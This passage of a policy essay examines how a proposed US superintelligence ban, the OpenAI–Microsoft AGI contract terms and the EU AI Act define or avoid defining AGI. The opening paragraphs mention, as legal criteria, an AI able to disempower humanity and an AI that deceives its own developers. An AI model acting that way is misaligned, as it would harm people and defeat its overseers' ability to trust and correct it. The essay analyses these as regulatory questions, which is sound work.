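The second test in Sanders and Casar's definition covers any system capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by undermining the US government. A machine could meet this test without being good at everything, for instance if it excelled at planning and at breaking into computer systems but could not comfort a child. The test also ignores the machine's goals. The ban would therefore apply to a perfectly friendly superintelligence, since it would be able to disempower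 people even if it never did. That is a defensible choice for a law, because nobody can yet reliably check the goals of such a machine.

The bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Read literally, the deception criterion could cover narrow AI such as a poker program, which deceives its opponents when it bluffs but is not a precursor of superintelligence. The drafters presumably meant a model that misleads its own developers, and a narrower description would exclude the poker program.

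According to Cappelletti, the bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Any future ban would still have to settle the same questions about breadth and human performance.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and the AGI clause

AGI became a contractual term when Microsoft started to invest in OpenAI in 2019. Microsoft received rights to use OpenAI's technology, except AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI, using the economic definition in OpenAI's charter.

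The arrangement was meant to stop an investor from controlling a technology that might transform the world. It also let OpenAI end some of Microsoft's rights by applying a vague phrase. OpenAI would have gained commercially from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft would have had good reason to dispute the declaration. In a lawsuit over it, the companies would have been asking a judge to decide what "most economically valuable work" means.

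The companies later added a financial measure. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported on a 2023 agreement that tied AGI to systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's early investors. Accountants can count profits, but profits are a poor measure of intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular narrow product, or earn nothing from a machine that did every job better than people if a competitor gave away an equally good one.

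Under new terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced on 28 October 2025, OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Verified AGI would also have less drastic consequences than under the earlier terms. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

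The panel solved the problem of an interested party judging its own claim, but it did not supply a definition. The announcement also did not name the panel's members or the tests they would use. Experts who disagree as much as Gary Marcus and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who considers even early language models general, could examine the same system and reach opposite conclusions. Whoever chose the members would therefore have had a large influence on the panel's decision.

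In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again so that payments no longer depended on AGI, a disputed concept. They announced that OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. Both companies could now plan without knowing when AGI would arrive or who would recognise it.

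When Greg Brockman said in September that OpenAI had reached AGI, he presented this as a personal belief, not a formal declaration. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration could have led to a panel review and an end to the revenue payments. Under the April terms, the payments would continue whatever he said. The change shows that two companies with a great deal of money at stake could do without a definition of AGI for this purpose. It doesn't prove that they had given up on defining AGI, since they had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell its models through other cloud providers.

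### How the European Union avoids AGI

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, doesn't depend on the terms AGI or superintelligence. Its main category for the companies that make the most widely used models is the "general-purpose AI model", defined as a model that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. "Competently" is a low standard, and the definition involves no comparison with people.

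"Significant generality" is as vague as some definitions of AGI, so the European Commission, which enforces these rules, added a rough test in guidelines it published in 2025. A model normally belongs in the category if its developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Under the guidelines, a model that exceeds this threshold but can only transcribe speech, for example, is too narrow to qualify.

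Developers of general-purpose models must document how they built them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", whose developers must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. For a typical language model, a developer can estimate the number as follows:

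Operations ≈ 6 × number of adjustable numbers in the model × number of word fragments in the training text

A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, trained on 15 trillion word fragments, would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the limit. With 17 trillion fragments, the total would be about 1.02 × 10²⁵, and the stricter rules would presumably apply. The developer can calculate this before training, but might have to finish the model and argue with experts for months to learn whether the model matched human cognition.

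A limit on training computation is clear, but it measures ability only indirectly. Engineers keep finding ways to train better models with fewer operations, so a model below the limit today may be more capable than one that was above it two years ago. The limit also leaves out most of the computing that a model uses after training. For example, about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to produce OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about fluid flow, but a limit on training does not depend on how many copies of a model a company runs together.

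Under the EU AI Act, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk or change the limit. The underlying standard is whether a model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this standard compares models with one another instead of with people, it rises as the technology improves, and regulators can apply it without deciding whether any model is an AGI.

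The Act also bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, in which people are treated unfairly because a system has rated their behaviour or character. These bans apply to simple programs as well as advanced ones. A superintelligence would not be illegal in Europe just for being superintelligent, although its developer would almost certainly have to follow the rules on systemic risk. People who want to prohibit superintelligence would see that as a serious gap, and to close it they would need the kind of definition that the Act's drafters avoided.
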